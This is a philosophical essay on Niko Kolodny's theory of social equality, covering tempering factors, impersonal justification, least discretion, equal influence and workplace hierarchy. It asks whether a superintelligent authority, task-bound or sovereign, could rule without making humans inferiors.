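# When unequal authority is compatible with social equality, and whether a superintelligence could meet the conditions

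## Social equality, unequal power and the question of superintelligent authority

Social equality is a condition in which no member of a society ranks above or below another. Philosophers who value it have to explain why some people who take orders are social inferiors and others are not. A passenger does not feel demeaned when she obeys a flight attendant who tells her to sit down and stow her bag, but a servant who obeys a lord is the lord's social inferior, even if the lord gives fewer orders than the attendant and gives them more politely. Both take orders, so taking orders cannot by itself be what makes the servant an inferior.

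The philosopher Niko Kolodny gives the most detailed account of the difference in *The Pecking Order* (2023). He argues that a concern to avoid standing beneath other people lies behind many familiar political ideas, including democracy, the rule of law and the objections to corruption and paternalism. Roughly, he thinks unequal power need not make anyone an inferior if enough mitigating conditions hold, such as an impersonal justification, limits on what the powerful can command, freedom to leave, and an equal opportunity for everyone subject to the power to influence how it is used. Kolodny had human officials in mind. Whether a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work) could meet the same conditions depends on what social equality is.

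### An ideal about relations between people

Bidadanure and Axelsen's *Egalitarianism* (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes distributive from relational egalitarians. Distributive egalitarians want people to have equal shares of some good, but they disagree about which good and how far a person's own choices should affect their share. Relational egalitarians want a community whose members stand as equals, without superiors and inferiors.

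Ronald Dworkin's theory is a pure example of the distributive strand. He imagined shipwreck survivors who bid clamshells for an island's resources until no survivor prefers anyone else's bundle to their own. This test covers only what each survivor holds, not who gives orders to whom. Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1999 that such theories had missed the point of equality. Iris Marion Young had already objected that a society cannot distribute power like a possession, because power exists only in relations that institutions sustain.

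A person can have more money than someone else and still have a lower social rank. A well-paid valet may be richer than a self-employed plumber, but the valet has a master and the plumber does not. Relational egalitarians still care about money, because large gaps in wealth let some people oppress others. They also want more than symmetry. As Bidadanure and Axelsen point out, two people who each treat the other as a child treat each other alike, but not as equals.

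Some relational writers stress equality of standing, where people respect one another and nobody looks down on anybody. Others stress equality of power, where nobody holds unchecked power over anybody else. Most human hierarchies meet both standards or fail both, but a ruling AI might meet only the first. Citizens could go on respecting one another as before while all of them obeyed a machine, and only equality of power would clearly be violated. In a review of *The Pecking Order*, Wilson (2024) remarks that social equality remains difficult to specify after a quarter-century of work. Kolodny's approach has the advantage of starting instead from inferiority, with a fairly definite list of what makes someone an inferior.

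### Power, authority and regard

A relation of inferiority, in Kolodny's sense, is an ongoing relation that sets one person beneath another through unequal power, authority or regard. *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, an undated draft he wrote before the book came out, lays out its elements. The relation has to last, so a buyer who haggles a seller down on one market day and overpays on the next is not the seller's superior on either day. It also has to rank the parties, with one identifiably higher than the other. Finally, it holds only between natural persons. Kolodny thinks it is a category mistake to ask whether someone is the equal of Indonesia or of Procter & Gamble. This restriction leaves it unclear whether an AI could be anyone's superior.

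Power is unequal when one person has more power over another than the other has in return. Besides force, power over someone includes the ability to withhold goods from them or shape the surroundings in which they live. An employer who reads a worker's email or leaves the workshop filthy, for example, exercises power without giving an order. How much power a person has depends on what they could do as well as what they actually do.

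De facto authority is the ability to issue commands that people generally obey, even if the commands create no moral duty and nobody believes that they do. Because advice is not a command, a superintelligence that only recommended a quarantine would lack authority, however reliably people followed the recommendation, though it might well have power. Authority also varies in how far it directs what people do. Kolodny compares a dispatcher, who gives drivers their destinations and arrival times, with the traffic code, which lets motorists go safely wherever they have decided to go. The dispatcher sets other people's ends for them, which a liberal state mostly does not do, so he finds a boss's authority in some ways more intensive than a government's.

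Regard covers the favorable responses that people get from others in their society, such as respect, courtesy and a willingness to serve their interests. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, a set of replies to critics, gives an example that isolates regard. Suppose the law prescribes harsher and more condemnatory punishments for assaults on White people than for assaults on Black people, but the two punishments deter equally well. White people are no safer and no more powerful as a result, but the law still marks them as the higher group.

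The same replies distinguish having power over a person from having more power than that person. Bondage is the extreme case of power over a person, and the bondsman can identify his master. In a caste system, a member of the lower caste may have no master, but every member of the higher caste has more power, authority or regard in the society they share. Kolodny discusses a cab driver who passes a person of color to pick up a White customer further along. The White customer has no power over the person left on the curb but still outranks him. An AI government could make some humans inferior to others in this way, for instance if its engineers had more say over it than everyone else did, even if the AI itself could not outrank anyone.

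### Being badly off, being invaded and being an inferior

Kolodny sorts complaints about unequal power into kinds to try to show that there is more wrong with it than the poverty and violence it often brings. A sceptic may suspect that those harms are the only problem.

An improvement complaint is that someone failed to put me in a better position to lead a fulfilling life when they could have done so without being unfair to others or sacrificing too much. It rests on my interest in how my own life goes, so what my neighbor has matters only when a benefactor must decide which of us to help. An invasion complaint is about what someone has done to my body, or perhaps my property, typically without my consent. Unlike an improvement complaint, it works as a constraint rather than a goal, so nobody may invade me simply because a greater good would come of it. A claim against inferiority is a claim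 not to stand in a relation of inferiority to another person. I could have this claim against a master who fed me well and never touched me.

Kolodny asks of each workplace grievance whether a worker without a boss could share it. Such a worker could share many of them. If competition forces self-employed workers to skip safety precautions, they face the same danger as employees whose boss orders them to skip the precautions, and the complaint in both cases is about the danger. His case Car Wash is different. An employer has sufficient business reason to fire an employee and also sufficient reason to keep him, so he would wrong nobody by doing either. He tells the employee, "Unless you wash my car, you're fired." The employee is no worse off than if the employer had simply fired him, because he has gained an option, and the employer has not touched his person or property. Most people will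 still think the employer wrongs him. Kolodny's explanation is that the employer has turned the power of his position into personal mastery over the employee.

In a second case, two workers who are alike in every relevant way both want overtime, and business reasons don't settle who, if anyone, should get it. If the employer gives hours to neither, neither has much to complain about. If he gives two hours to one and none to the other, the total benefit rises and the second worker is no worse off, but that worker now has a grievance. No such grievance arises between strangers; for example, a driver who picks up one hitchhiker does not owe a lift to the next.

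These cases show that the two familiar kinds of complaint miss something, but they show less clearly what it is. Republican political theorists would say it is domination, which is exposure to another's uncontrolled capacity to interfere in one's choices, whether or not anyone uses it. Distributive egalitarians have a different reply, which Bidadanure and Axelsen set out. If equal relations matter because they protect self-respect and let people flourish, then self-respect and flourishing are themselves goods, and the question is how they are distributed. Against this, Bidadanure and Axelsen describe an older woman in an institution whose carers talk to her as if she were a child, but who cannot recognize the disrespect and suffers no harm from it. They think the carers still wrong her, and it is hard to say which good she lacks.

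Kolodny (2024), in an essay also titled *The Pecking Order*, calls the argument cumulative and asks doubtful readers to work through several instances before they decide whether noninferiority is a freestanding value. A reader who is still unconvinced after doing so will regard much of what follows as a roundabout discussion of welfare or freedom. But the intuition about the car wash is strong, and neither welfare nor bodily integrity easily accounts for it.

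### Tempering and outweighing

Suppose a factory worker runs a dangerous machine. Her employer can pay her extra for the danger or put a guard on the machine. The extra pay may make the job worth taking, but only the guard reduces the danger.

Kolodny thinks that the right conditions on unequal power work like the guard. A passenger has little or no humiliation to put up with for the sake of a safe flight, because the attendant can give orders only between boarding and leaving the plane, and only about things that bear on a safe and decorous flight. Kolodny takes slavery as an extreme case. If a person could leave a slave contract at will, it would be unclear in what sense he was a slave. Kolodny's point is that the freedom to leave changes the relation itself, not that a man who stays has only himself to blame. This would also explain why people accept mentors, teachers and priests without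 treating each one as a regrettable concession to efficiency, and why they tend to notice the conditions only when one is absent.

A tempering condition is any feature of unequal power that makes it less of a relation of inferiority. The term covers what Kolodny lists separately in the draft as "tempering factors" and "correctives". Bistagnino (2025), in *Rescuing Democratic Representation From Equal Influence*, groups them together when she summarizes the book, and writes that, for Kolodny, hierarchies with appropriate tempering are justified and those without it are not. That summary is convenient, but it blurs the distinction between reducing a loss and justifying it. A surgeon can justify an amputation, but the patient has still lost a leg. Kolodny claims that tempered inequality involves less of a loss to begin with. The tempering can also be partial, in which case it weakens the complaint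 without removing it.

Having good reason to accept a ruler is different from keeping equal standing with that ruler, and the difference matters whenever the ruler governs well. A lord might drain the marshes, end the famines and settle disputes more fairly than any court in the country. His tenants may have excellent reasons to keep him, but however prosperous they are, he is still their lord. Similarly, an AI that cured diseases might give people enough reason to accept its rule, but the cures alone would not show that those people had kept their equal standing.

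### Two imagined arrangements

Kolodny imagines that people on the margins of the first kingdoms and empires must already have asked whether a large society, with divided roles and concentrated authority, could be reconciled with the equality they had guarded before. The question now extends to AI because several companies say they aim to build superintelligence, which would be an obvious candidate to make decisions that are too fast or too complicated for humans. Much of the argument over handing such decisions to a machine is about whether it would be safe and competent, but a person could grant both and still object to living under it.

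Two arrangements make the objection easier to examine. The first is a task-bound authority, a superintelligence with binding power over one defined matter, such as pandemic response. It can close schools, order quarantines and decide who gets a scarce vaccine first, but human institutions still decide everything else, including income tax and criminal sentences. The second is a superintelligent sovereign, which has final authority over all public matters, from taxation and war to the school curriculum, and which no court or parliament can overrule.

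Both systems are, by stipulation, competent and well-meaning. They judge the evidence correctly, pursue the public interest, treat people's claims fairly and respect their rights over their own bodies. No real system comes with such a guarantee, and anyone deciding whether to install one would want to know a lot about how it might fail. The stipulation rules out improvement and invasion complaints, so any remaining objection is about rank, and better engineering of the system's judgment or motives would not answer it.

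The task-bound authority resembles the flight attendant, and the sovereign resembles the lord, but only loosely. A quarantine order can keep people in their homes for months, and they can't leave a pandemic the way passengers leave a plane at the next airport. Unlike the lord, the sovereign has no family to enrich and no personal chores, such as washing cars, to give anyone.

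## Kolodny's view: when unequal power does not make people inferiors

Unlike the lord's authority, the flight attendant's is brief and limited to a narrow subject, and passengers who object to it can complain to the airline or go to court. Kolodny considers what each of these features contributes. He then argues that people's relations with the state have almost none of them, so officials who govern their equals must meet further, more demanding conditions.

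### Six tempering factors

Kolodny lists six tempering factors in *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*. One is that the inequality arises only in a chance encounter. For example, a woman whose car is stuck in a snowdrift depends entirely on the one driver who stops, but he does not become her superior, because nothing in their society will make her depend on him again.

Restaurant servers who live on tips complicate the idea that a short encounter can keep unequal power from making someone an inferior. A customer who makes a server's tip depend on whether she plays along with verbal harassment may never come back, so she has no lasting relation with him. But another customer will soon have the same power over her. Kolodny tentatively suggests that if one person would be her superior by holding that position permanently, then each customer who holds it in turn is her superior while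 he holds it. If Kolodny is right, a short encounter helps prevent inferiority only when the position of power is short-lived too.

Unequal power can also be limited to certain times, places and contexts. Teachers can tell students what to do only in class, and only for a semester or a course of schooling. Limits on what can be ordered are a separate factor. A teacher can set a student an essay, which contributes to her education, but cannot send her to pick up his dry cleaning. An employer who could order anything at all until five o'clock would have power limited in time but not in content.

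Another factor is the freedom to exit, as in the slave contract that a person could leave at will. Kolodny treats this as a kind of equality of opportunity, by which he means that people remain free to leave, not that everyone has the same chance of gaining the superior position. If a society drew lots at birth to decide who would be a master and who would be a servant, everyone would have had the same chance, but the servants would still be inferiors.

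Another factor is that the unequal power is not final but subject to a higher decision that does not involve the same inequality. Kolodny's idea is that equality higher up in a hierarchy tempers inequality lower down. If an owner can overrule a foreman, the worker may simply have two superiors. But if a legislature that she can influence as much as anyone else regulates both the owner and the foreman, she has some standing over the arrangement she works under.

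Finally, the two people may be equals in some other relationship that their society recognizes. Off campus, a teacher and a student are both citizens. After a flight, the flight attendants and passengers are all travelers looking for a ride into town.

Some of these factors, such as limits on hours and content, reduce the power itself. Equal citizenship leaves the teacher's power in the classroom unchanged but changes what it means for the student to be under it. Kolodny gives no formula for combining the factors, saying only that they make the charge of inferiority "out of place, or at any rate weaker". This is enough to explain why nobody resents the flight attendant, since nearly all the factors apply to her, but it helps less with mixed cases, where only three of the six apply.

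In *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, a review of the book, Sharp (2023) raises a related doubt. Kolodny's theory brings together complaints about power and complaints about regard, and Sharp asks why the same factors should answer both. Most of the six factors concern power and authority. If the law values a person less than her neighbor, it helps her little that no official can order her about after five o'clock. The draft leaves regard aside, so its list is best read as an account of when power and authority are tolerable between equals.

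### The state and the firm

None of the six factors does much to keep a state's power from making people inferiors. The state is an established structure, and people deal with it all their lives. It affects most of their activities, and there are few limits on what it can do to them or command them to do. Emigrating is difficult, and an emigrant usually only exchanges one state for another. The state's decisions are typically final, with no further appeal except what Kolodny, using John Locke's phrase, calls the "appeal to heaven".

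When some citizens decide what the state does and others have no say, it is also hard to find another relation in which everyone is an equal. The teacher and the student were equals as citizens, but here citizenship itself is unequal. People would have to look for equality in a club or a parish, and in a society with many religions, regions and professions, most pairs of citizens do not share one.

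These features matter more because Kolodny thinks the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people", rather than a force of nature. Some of those people have vastly more power and authority than the rest, and unless further conditions are met, the rest have a complaint about being beneath them. A superintelligent sovereign would share most of these features, since its authority would be lasting and final and would extend to any subject, but it is much less clear that being subject to it would mean being subject to other people.

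Many political philosophers say the state needs a special justification because it uses or threatens force. Kolodny disagrees, and in the draft he argues that a state that never enforced its directives could still be objectionable. Sharp reports that the book makes the same case at greater length and adds that a fairly simple justification can answer the usual complaints about force. The disagreement affects whether employees have a parallel objection to their bosses. They might if the objection to the state is about being other people's inferiors, but not if it is about prisons and police, since a firm cannot imprison anyone.

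How far the parallel goes depends on how many of the six factors a firm has. Employment is an ongoing relation, so it can't be excused as a chance encounter. The law mostly determines whether a boss's power is limited in time and content. Employers in most of the United States can dismiss people at will, and Kolodny thinks this means that neither limit is in place. Labor laws could supply both by letting managers give orders only about work, on the shop floor and during working hours. They could also require a good reason for firing someone, and stop managers from monitoring private messages or using their position to extract personal favors or support for a political cause.

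Public policy can also make it easier to quit, through a generous safety net, retraining and guaranteed state jobs for people who cannot find other work. Kolodny still doubts that exit will ever be quite enough. As Marxists have long pointed out, a worker who can leave any particular boss may still be unable to avoid having a boss. Quitting can also bring losses that policy cannot easily prevent. A worker may have spent years learning skills that are useful only at one firm, and firms often pay more than the worker could get elsewhere, because the fear of losing those wages makes people work harder.

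The firm does better on the last two factors. A democratic legal order regulates the firm from above, and outside work the manager is just another citizen. But both advantages come from the state. A boss in a dictatorship answers to a legal order that his workers cannot influence, and he may outrank them after work as well. If Kolodny is right that firms are easier to reconcile with equality than states are, this is partly because a firm can rely on a state whose citizens are already equals, while a state has nothing similar to rely on.

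Kolodny is not satisfied with the view that the state has to be democratic while a firm only has to restrain its bosses, which is roughly how capitalist democracies work. He thinks it doesn't explain why these particular tempering factors should remove the need for democracy and not for some other condition. Besides, a boss sets workers' goals for them in a way that most laws do not. But he also rejects one argument for democracy in the firm as too quick. The philosopher Joshua Cohen, as Kolodny quotes him, argued in 1989 that anyone who contributes to a cooperative activity, is subject to its rules and can assess them has a right to take part in setting them. Kolodny replies that a university class and a commercial flight are also cooperative activities with rules, and hardly anybody thinks the passengers should vote on how to run the flight.

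Kolodny also notes that people already expect different things of firms and states. A restaurant that employs people to dress up as a mouse can surely let go of an employee who would rather walk dogs for a living, but nobody should lose their citizenship for that preference. The draft leaves the question of workplace democracy open.

### Impersonal Justification, Least Discretion and Equal Influence

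Because the six factors help little in the case of the state, Kolodny proposes three further conditions, which he calls "correctives" in the draft. They are meant to ensure that people who are subject to a superior power are not thereby subject to the person who exercises it. Two of them concern offices, by which Kolodny means arrangements in which someone makes certain decisions, by certain processes, with certain consequences for the people subject to those decisions.

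Impersonal Justification requires that impersonal reasons justify the office, meaning reasons that do not rest on the agent's own interests, projects or relationships as such. Kolodny explains the idea with the pronoun "my". You may have no complaint if I pass up a chance to help your child because my child needs my attention. But I can't justify having power over you on the grounds that it would get my child some attention. The fact that some child would get attention could count in favor of the arrangement, but the fact that the child is mine adds nothing.

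Everyone has reason to favor their own children, but that does not make the reason impersonal. It gives each person a reason to look after one particular child, whereas an impersonal reason to help children does not favor mine over yours. Kolodny assumes that the main impersonal reasons are reasons to promote the public interest, by which he means improving everyone's situation as far as fairness to others allows.

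The condition also requires comparing the office with its alternatives. Given the relevant background, the office's existence and operation must serve impersonal reasons at least as well as any alternative, and better than any alternative that does not involve a similar inequality. Suppose one commissioner decides who in a city gets a scarce vaccine first. Her office has to serve the public interest at least as well as every other way of deciding, including appointing a commissioner with different powers. It also has to do better than every arrangement that would not put someone in a similar position over the residents. If a lottery would do exactly as well, the city should hold the lottery because it is the more equal arrangement.

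This test is much harder to pass than a requirement that an office do some good. The lord who drained the marshes did much good, but his lordship fails the test if his tenants could have drained them equally well through a board they ran together. Whether an office passes also depends on circumstances. The same office might pass in a country where messages take a week to arrive but fail in one where everybody can vote by phone.

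In the book, according to Bistagnino, Kolodny accepts a wider range of reasons, which may be either globally or locally impersonal. Globally impersonal reasons include promoting the public good and protecting rights. Locally impersonal reasons are those that people on both sides of the inequality share equally, as compatriots share duties of mutual aid. So a national health service could pass the test even though it puts its own members ahead of strangers abroad, because a minister and a patient stand in the same relation to the purpose of caring for members.

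Least Discretion requires an official to exercise discretion only when she could not serve the impersonal reasons that justify her office as well without it. She can still use judgment rather than follow rules mechanically, because Kolodny thinks the point of having offices is largely to benefit from someone's judgment about particular cases.

Equal Influence holds to the extent that everyone who is subject to superior power and authority has as much opportunity as anyone else for informed, autonomous influence over its exercise. This can also be influence over how decisions are delegated, as when people elect representatives. If nobody has more opportunity to influence the power than I do, I cannot say that I am beneath any other individual because he controls it. I still have far less influence than the People as a whole, but Kolodny thinks that I can't be the inferior of a collective.

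Equal Influence compares individuals with each other and sets no minimum. If we take it literally, a society would satisfy it even if nobody had any opportunity to influence the power over them, since nobody would have more than anybody else. This hardly matters when the ruler is human, because a ruler always has some influence over his own decisions, but it would matter a great deal if the ruler were a machine.

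Equal Influence is also not enough by itself to make people social equals. Sharp considers a million bondsmen who jointly choose their next master. They have equal influence over the choice, but they are still in bondage. Likewise, an elected absolute monarch would not be the social equal of his subjects. Sharp thinks this objection is powerful but oversimplifies Kolodny's view, which requires people to have continuing influence over the power, with regular elections, and requires the other conditions as well. The bondsmen's master has no impersonally justified office and no limit on his discretion, so a vote every few years would not fix most of what is wrong with his position.

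### Separating the office from the person

According to Kolodny, Impersonal Justification and Least Discretion work together by separating an office from whoever holds it. He cites Max Weber on the modern state and quotes the philosopher Arthur Ripstein, who wrote that officials may act only for the purposes their mandate defines. A taxpayer dealing with a properly constituted tax office obeys the office rather than the official who happens to be applying its rules, whereas a lord's tenant obeys the lord himself. Since Kolodny holds that only natural persons can be superiors or inferiors, subjection to the office is not a relation of inferiority.

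The separation has several parts. If an office serves reasons, the official cannot act on a whim or give someone special treatment because she is Lady Gaga. If it serves only impersonal reasons, he cannot favor his daughter either. And if he uses no more discretion than those reasons require, little in his decisions is particular to him.

One objection to Impersonal Justification is that it seems to be an ordinary appeal to good results, and the case of the lord's tenants showed that good results can justify a ruler's power without making him any less a ruler. Kolodny would answer that the condition changes whose power it is. This is convincing for the part of the condition that excludes personal reasons, because if the official's own interests play no part in justifying a power, it is clearly less his in one sense. It is less convincing for the comparative part. Suppose a conscientious commissioner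 distributes vaccines slightly less well than a lottery would. Her office fails the test, but the residents are not obviously more subject to her personally. Kolodny could reply that no purpose now justifies her power over them, so the only explanation left for it is that she has it. That reply depends heavily on whether an unjustified office must belong to its occupant, and people sometimes put up with pointless bureaucracies without thinking of the clerks as their masters.

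The separation between office and occupant is also a matter of degree. Kolodny writes that people are "not, or less," subject to the occupant, and that the power belongs to the office only to the extent possible. Two equally careful judges may give different sentences for the same offense, and a defendant who gets the harsher one has some reason to feel subject to that judge personally. Least Discretion makes the outcome depend less on who holds the office, but it can't remove that dependence entirely, because the office exists partly to make use of somebody's judgment.

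### Three workplace cases and three duties

Kolodny tests the two conditions of office on cases in which a boss seems to wrong someone and the usual explanations fail. He first needs to know why there are bosses at all, because an office is answerable to the reasons that justify it, and he takes his answer from economics. In 1937 Ronald Coase argued that bargaining over every task separately would be expensive, and that no contract can cover everything that might come up. Workers therefore agree to follow directions within certain limits, and the boss fills in the details later. Other economists have stressed the need for someone to settle disputes inside a firm, or to monitor people whose individual contributions to teamwork are hard to tell apart. In each version, the boss exists to make production efficient, which can benefit everyone.

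Kolodny understands efficiency broadly. A boss who makes a fishing boat more productive by risking the crew's lives does not serve the reasons for having his office if the only result is slightly cheaper fish. The final standard is the public interest, which includes fairness to the crew.

In Nepotistic Promotion, a boss promotes his nephew without a business reason, passing over an employee who would be far better at the job. The employee loses something, and so do the people who would have benefited from her work. The boss has violated what Kolodny calls the Duty to Execute, the duty to take due care in one's official role to make good decisions that promote the public interest.

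Kolodny argues that this official duty is stricter than the ordinary duty to do good. A private person can often decline to promote the public interest because it would cost him income, or because he wants to spend the time helping his nephew with a résumé. An official may not count these kinds of personal interests against his duty. Suppose that someone offers a state official, whom Kolodny calls Grafton, a bribe to make a worse decision. Grafton gives up income if he refuses, but nobody thinks that this loss releases him from his duty.

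Impersonal Justification explains the difference. An office whose holder may sacrifice the public interest to his nephew's career serves impersonal reasons less well than an otherwise similar office whose holder may not, so the first office fails the condition. The Duty to Execute therefore follows from the condition on the office, and the boss needs no unusual obligation to be good.

Car Wash, the threat to fire a man unless he washes the boss's car, needs another explanation. The boss had sufficient reason either to fire the man or to keep him, so neither decision violates the Duty to Execute. The same is true if Grafton takes a bribe to choose between two equally good decisions. Both officials act wrongly because of their reasons for deciding. They violate what Kolodny calls the Duty to Exclude, a duty not to use an office for certain improper reasons.

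Kolodny derives the Duty to Exclude from Least Discretion. A reason is improper if the official could serve the purposes of the office just as well without being sensitive to it. The boss can run the business just as well without letting his decisions depend on who washes his car. If he lets them depend on it, he exercises discretion that his job does not need, and the extra discretion is his own. He violates the duty even if he was allowed to choose the outcome. An observer could detect a violation of the Duty to Execute from the outcome alone, but would need to know something about the official's motives to detect a violation of the Duty to Exclude.

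In Favoritism, the case of the unequal overtime, the boss may have had no improper motive. Kolodny gives a clearer example in which two people, Dee and Dum, apply for an exemption, and their cases are the same in all relevant respects. The official could properly grant or refuse either request. She grants Dee's and refuses Dum's without ever thinking about bribes or relatives. Dum still has a complaint, and Kolodny says the official has violated a Duty to Treat Equally.

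This duty also comes from Least Discretion. The official had to use her judgment in Dee's case, but she can then serve the purposes of her office just as well by applying the same judgment to every case she recognizes as the same. Doing so would even save her from having to think the matter through again, and Dum would know what to expect. Discretion to refuse Dum is therefore more than her office requires.

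The Duty to Treat Equally therefore fundamentally protects Dum from the official, rather than keeping Dee and Dum equal to each other. This helps explain why favoritism is objectionable in some places and not others, although it can seem to get Dum's complaint wrong, since what bothers him is presumably that Dee got an exemption and he did not. A driver who picks up one hitchhiker and not the next holds no office, so the duty does not apply. Kolodny's version also fits cases in which equal shares are impossible. If there is one dose of vaccine and two equally deserving patients, most people would accept a lottery even though one patient goes without, and a lottery leaves the official no discretion to abuse.

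Kolodny finds it unhelpful to explain the three cases in the more familiar way, by saying that the boss treats people arbitrarily. People are free to be arbitrary in much of their lives, and nobody objects to random acts of kindness. Inconsistency might show that a boss is irrational, but Dum's complaint is a moral one. It makes more sense if the official has power over him that only her office can excuse, and she has used it in a way that the office does not require. Kolodny locates the wrong in what the boss actually does, whereas republicans, who describe the same cases as domination, would locate it in what he is able to do.

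Small family shops fit Kolodny's view less well. Many people do not mind much if the owner hires her relatives first and lays them off last, even though she has authority over her other employees. Kolodny notes this reaction at the end of the draft and asks what explains it, but does not answer. Perhaps people see the shop as part of the owner's private life, or perhaps they are too forgiving. Either way, the personal reasons that Impersonal Justification excludes from government seem to have some place in at least one kind of workplace.

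### From *Rule Over None II* to *The Pecking Order*

Kolodny has changed his mind about how much of this depends on democracy. In his article *Rule Over None II* (2014), he justified democracy by its place in a society of equals. He set aside several common arguments for it, which appeal to giving people what they want, a kind of self-government or the value of civic engagement. Sharp calls the book a "striking departure" from this earlier work because it entertains the possibility that democracy is not necessary to temper hierarchy. The other factors might be enough together.

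Bistagnino writes that Impersonal Justification and Least Discretion allow Kolodny to defend the superior power of officials as morally legitimate even without Equal Influence, though he would not call such power democratic. Sharp says only that Kolodny leaves the matter open. Sharp's more cautious reading seems safer, because the draft treats the need for all three correctives as especially urgent for the state, and an office that is defensible all things considered might still leave some people beneath others. If Equal Influence is necessary, a superintelligent sovereign whom nobody can influence is ruled out however impartial it is, but if the other factors might be enough, we need to examine them in detail.

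In the book, Kolodny also drops the separation between tempering factors and correctives, and treats them all as tempering factors of two main kinds. Primary factors limit the inequality itself, for instance by restricting its content or context or by letting people avoid it without giving anything up. Secondary factors apply to inequalities that people cannot or should not limit in this way. For example, a state that could act only at certain times, and that anybody could ignore, would be easier to reconcile with equality but much less useful.

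Kolodny then divides the secondary factors into two kinds. The "vertical" factors, which include Impersonal Justification, Least Discretion and Equal Influence, concern people's relation to officials. They are meant to ensure that being subject to the state does not make a person inferior to the individuals who run it. The "horizontal" factors concern citizens' relations with one another. They are needed because even if no official is my superior, the state might still treat my neighbor as worth more than me, and then she would outrank me although neither of us governs the other.

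In the book, Kolodny gives the name Downward Equalization to the idea that equality higher up tempers inequality lower down. In the draft, he uses this idea mainly to explain why a firm in a democracy is tolerable. In the book, he also uses it, together with Equal Influence, to explain how voters who control their officials can avoid being inferior to them.

### Four simpler conditions

Kolodny's dozen or so factors overlap and are hard to keep in mind together. On a simpler version of the same view, unequal authority is compatible with equality if it is impersonally justified, limited to a task, accountable, and open to all. People who have never read Kolodny would probably recognize these four conditions. They are convenient for examining a superintelligence, but some match Kolodny's own conditions much more closely than others.

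Impersonal justification is the closest match, since Kolodny uses the same words. But in ordinary speech, a ruler is impersonal if he is impartial and takes nothing for himself. Kolodny's test is stricter, because even an incorruptible governor fails it if a more equal arrangement would have served the public just as well.

"Limited to a task" corresponds to three of Kolodny's items. Limits of time, place and context and limits of content restrict what a power covers, while Least Discretion restricts how officials use it within those bounds. An official can meet either kind of restriction without meeting the other. A parking inspector has a very narrow task but violates Least Discretion whenever he lets off his friends. A head of government might have enormous powers in a war and use no more discretion than the war required. She would satisfy Least Discretion, but her authority would not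 be limited to a task in the way that a flight attendant's is.

The match is looser for accountability, which usually means that officials have to explain what they have done and that somebody can punish or remove them if the explanation is bad. The closest items in Kolodny's draft are the possibility of appeal to a higher decision that is not itself unequal, and Equal Influence, but neither is quite the same as accountability. A company director who has to justify himself every quarter to three large shareholders is accountable, but this gives his employees no more influence over him. Equal Influence requires that everyone subject to the power have the same opportunity to influence it, and that influence should bear on future decisions as well as past ones.

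"Open to all" is the loosest of the four. It usually means that anyone can compete for a position, so no family or caste monopolizes it. None of the three correctives requires this. Equal Influence gives everyone the same opportunity to affect who holds office or what officials do, but the same few people could still always be elected. The equality of opportunity among Kolodny's tempering factors is only the freedom to leave. In the discussion of his book, the closest ideas to open office are rotation, in which people take turns, and the selection of officials by lot. Sharp thinks Kolodny is too dismissive of such methods, since people who take turns in office don't spend long under any one person's power.

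## Other egalitarian tests of acceptable authority

A member of parliament has far more power than an ordinary voter, but hardly anyone regards her as the voter's social superior. Every relational egalitarian has to explain why not, and Kolodny's long list of conditions is one way to do it. Other philosophers have proposed shorter tests, some of which leave open whether a society of equals has to be a democracy.

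*Representative Democracy and Social Equality* (Ingham 2021) compares representative democracy with two rivals. In a political meritocracy, which Daniel Bell has defended, high officials gain the power to make laws through examinations and promotions. In an epistocracy, which Jason Brennan has defended, voters elect the officials, but only people who pass a competence test can vote. Ingham thinks that anyone who defends representative democracy on grounds of social equality must show that it serves social equality better than both rivals do.

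### Command within an office

In her work on bureaucracy and the workplace, Elizabeth Anderson accepts that one person may command another when the superior's office limits what he can order, rules govern how he gives orders, and he has to answer for what he does. A tax inspector, for example, can demand receipts but not favors, and a taxpayer who thinks the inspector has gone too far can appeal to someone with the power to overrule him.

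Anderson (2022) argues in *Equality and Freedom in the Workplace* that employers and workers seldom negotiate the terms of a job. Defenders of free markets and their liberal critics both imagine such a negotiation when they argue, as they often do, about whether workers freely accept their contracts. An employer hands a new worker a mop, a uniform or an office key and tells her when to show up, but nobody mentions the most important terms. If nothing settles which orders she has to obey, her boss can decide as he goes along. On Anderson's test, this is more objectionable than her having to take orders at all.

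In government, Anderson relies on democracy to make officials answerable. Cox (2022), in *Democracy and Social Equality*, quotes her view that "democratically accountable officeholders" do not form a class of rulers above a class of ruled, since they act as the people's agents. Viehoff (2019), in *Power and Equality*, finds two possible arguments behind this view. One is that officials ought to serve the public interest, and people need a say in what it requires so that everyone's interests count equally. The other is that public ends simply are the ends that the people set for themselves. The difference matters if an unelected ruler could identify the public interest perfectly. People would then no longer need votes to protect their interests, but they would still not be setting their own ends.

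Anderson's test is easiest to apply in the middle of an organization, where a clerk answers to a manager and the manager answers to a director. The director must also answer to someone, but the chain cannot go up forever. Unless the highest officials answer to the people they govern, everyone below them ultimately answers to officials who answer to no one.

### Castes and friendships

Viehoff thinks egalitarians have two ideals in mind when they talk about people relating as equals: a society without castes and a friendship between equals. He argues that these ideals have different implications for power.

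In a caste society, a servant remains a servant even when he has no master, and everyone he meets treats him accordingly. His rank also affects many things unrelated to the reason he has it. Viehoff imagines a school that ranks all its students by grades, publishes the ranking, and expects everyone to congratulate those who do well. He doesn't think this makes the best students socially superior to the others, though they would be if the others had to obey them or carry their belongings.

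Special privileges are not enough to make a caste either. Suppose doctors on duty can park where nobody else can, and other drivers must move aside when a doctor turns on her flashing light. In another society, lords have the same privileges for their carriages. The rules are almost identical, but only the lords are superiors, and Viehoff thinks this is because the two societies justify their rules differently. Anyone might need a doctor in a hurry, so people who think everyone's interests are equally important can still agree to let doctors through. The lords' privileges rest on the assumption that lords matter more than commoners.

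Viehoff concludes that unequal power creates a social hierarchy only where the people living with it cannot reasonably see a justification compatible with everyone's equal moral significance. A justification known only to a few philosophers would not prevent the hierarchy, because the complaint is about what a society's own norms imply about its members. On this view, equal power is a "baseline", and people should share power equally unless there is a good reason not to. Such a reason cancels the case for equality instead of outweighing it, so there is nothing to regret, at least as far as rank is concerned.

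Viehoff gives the example of a nomadic tribe in conflict with another over hunting grounds. One member happens to meet someone from the other tribe, and the two negotiate hunting rules that will bind both tribes for years. Nobody authorized her to do this, and the rest of her tribe cannot easily leave. They accept the rules because they urgently need some and have no better way to get them. Viehoff thinks she had more power than the others without becoming their superior. The example would be more convincing if she negotiated for the tribe every year, because Kolodny could reply that her power came from a chance encounter, which is already on his list of tempering factors.

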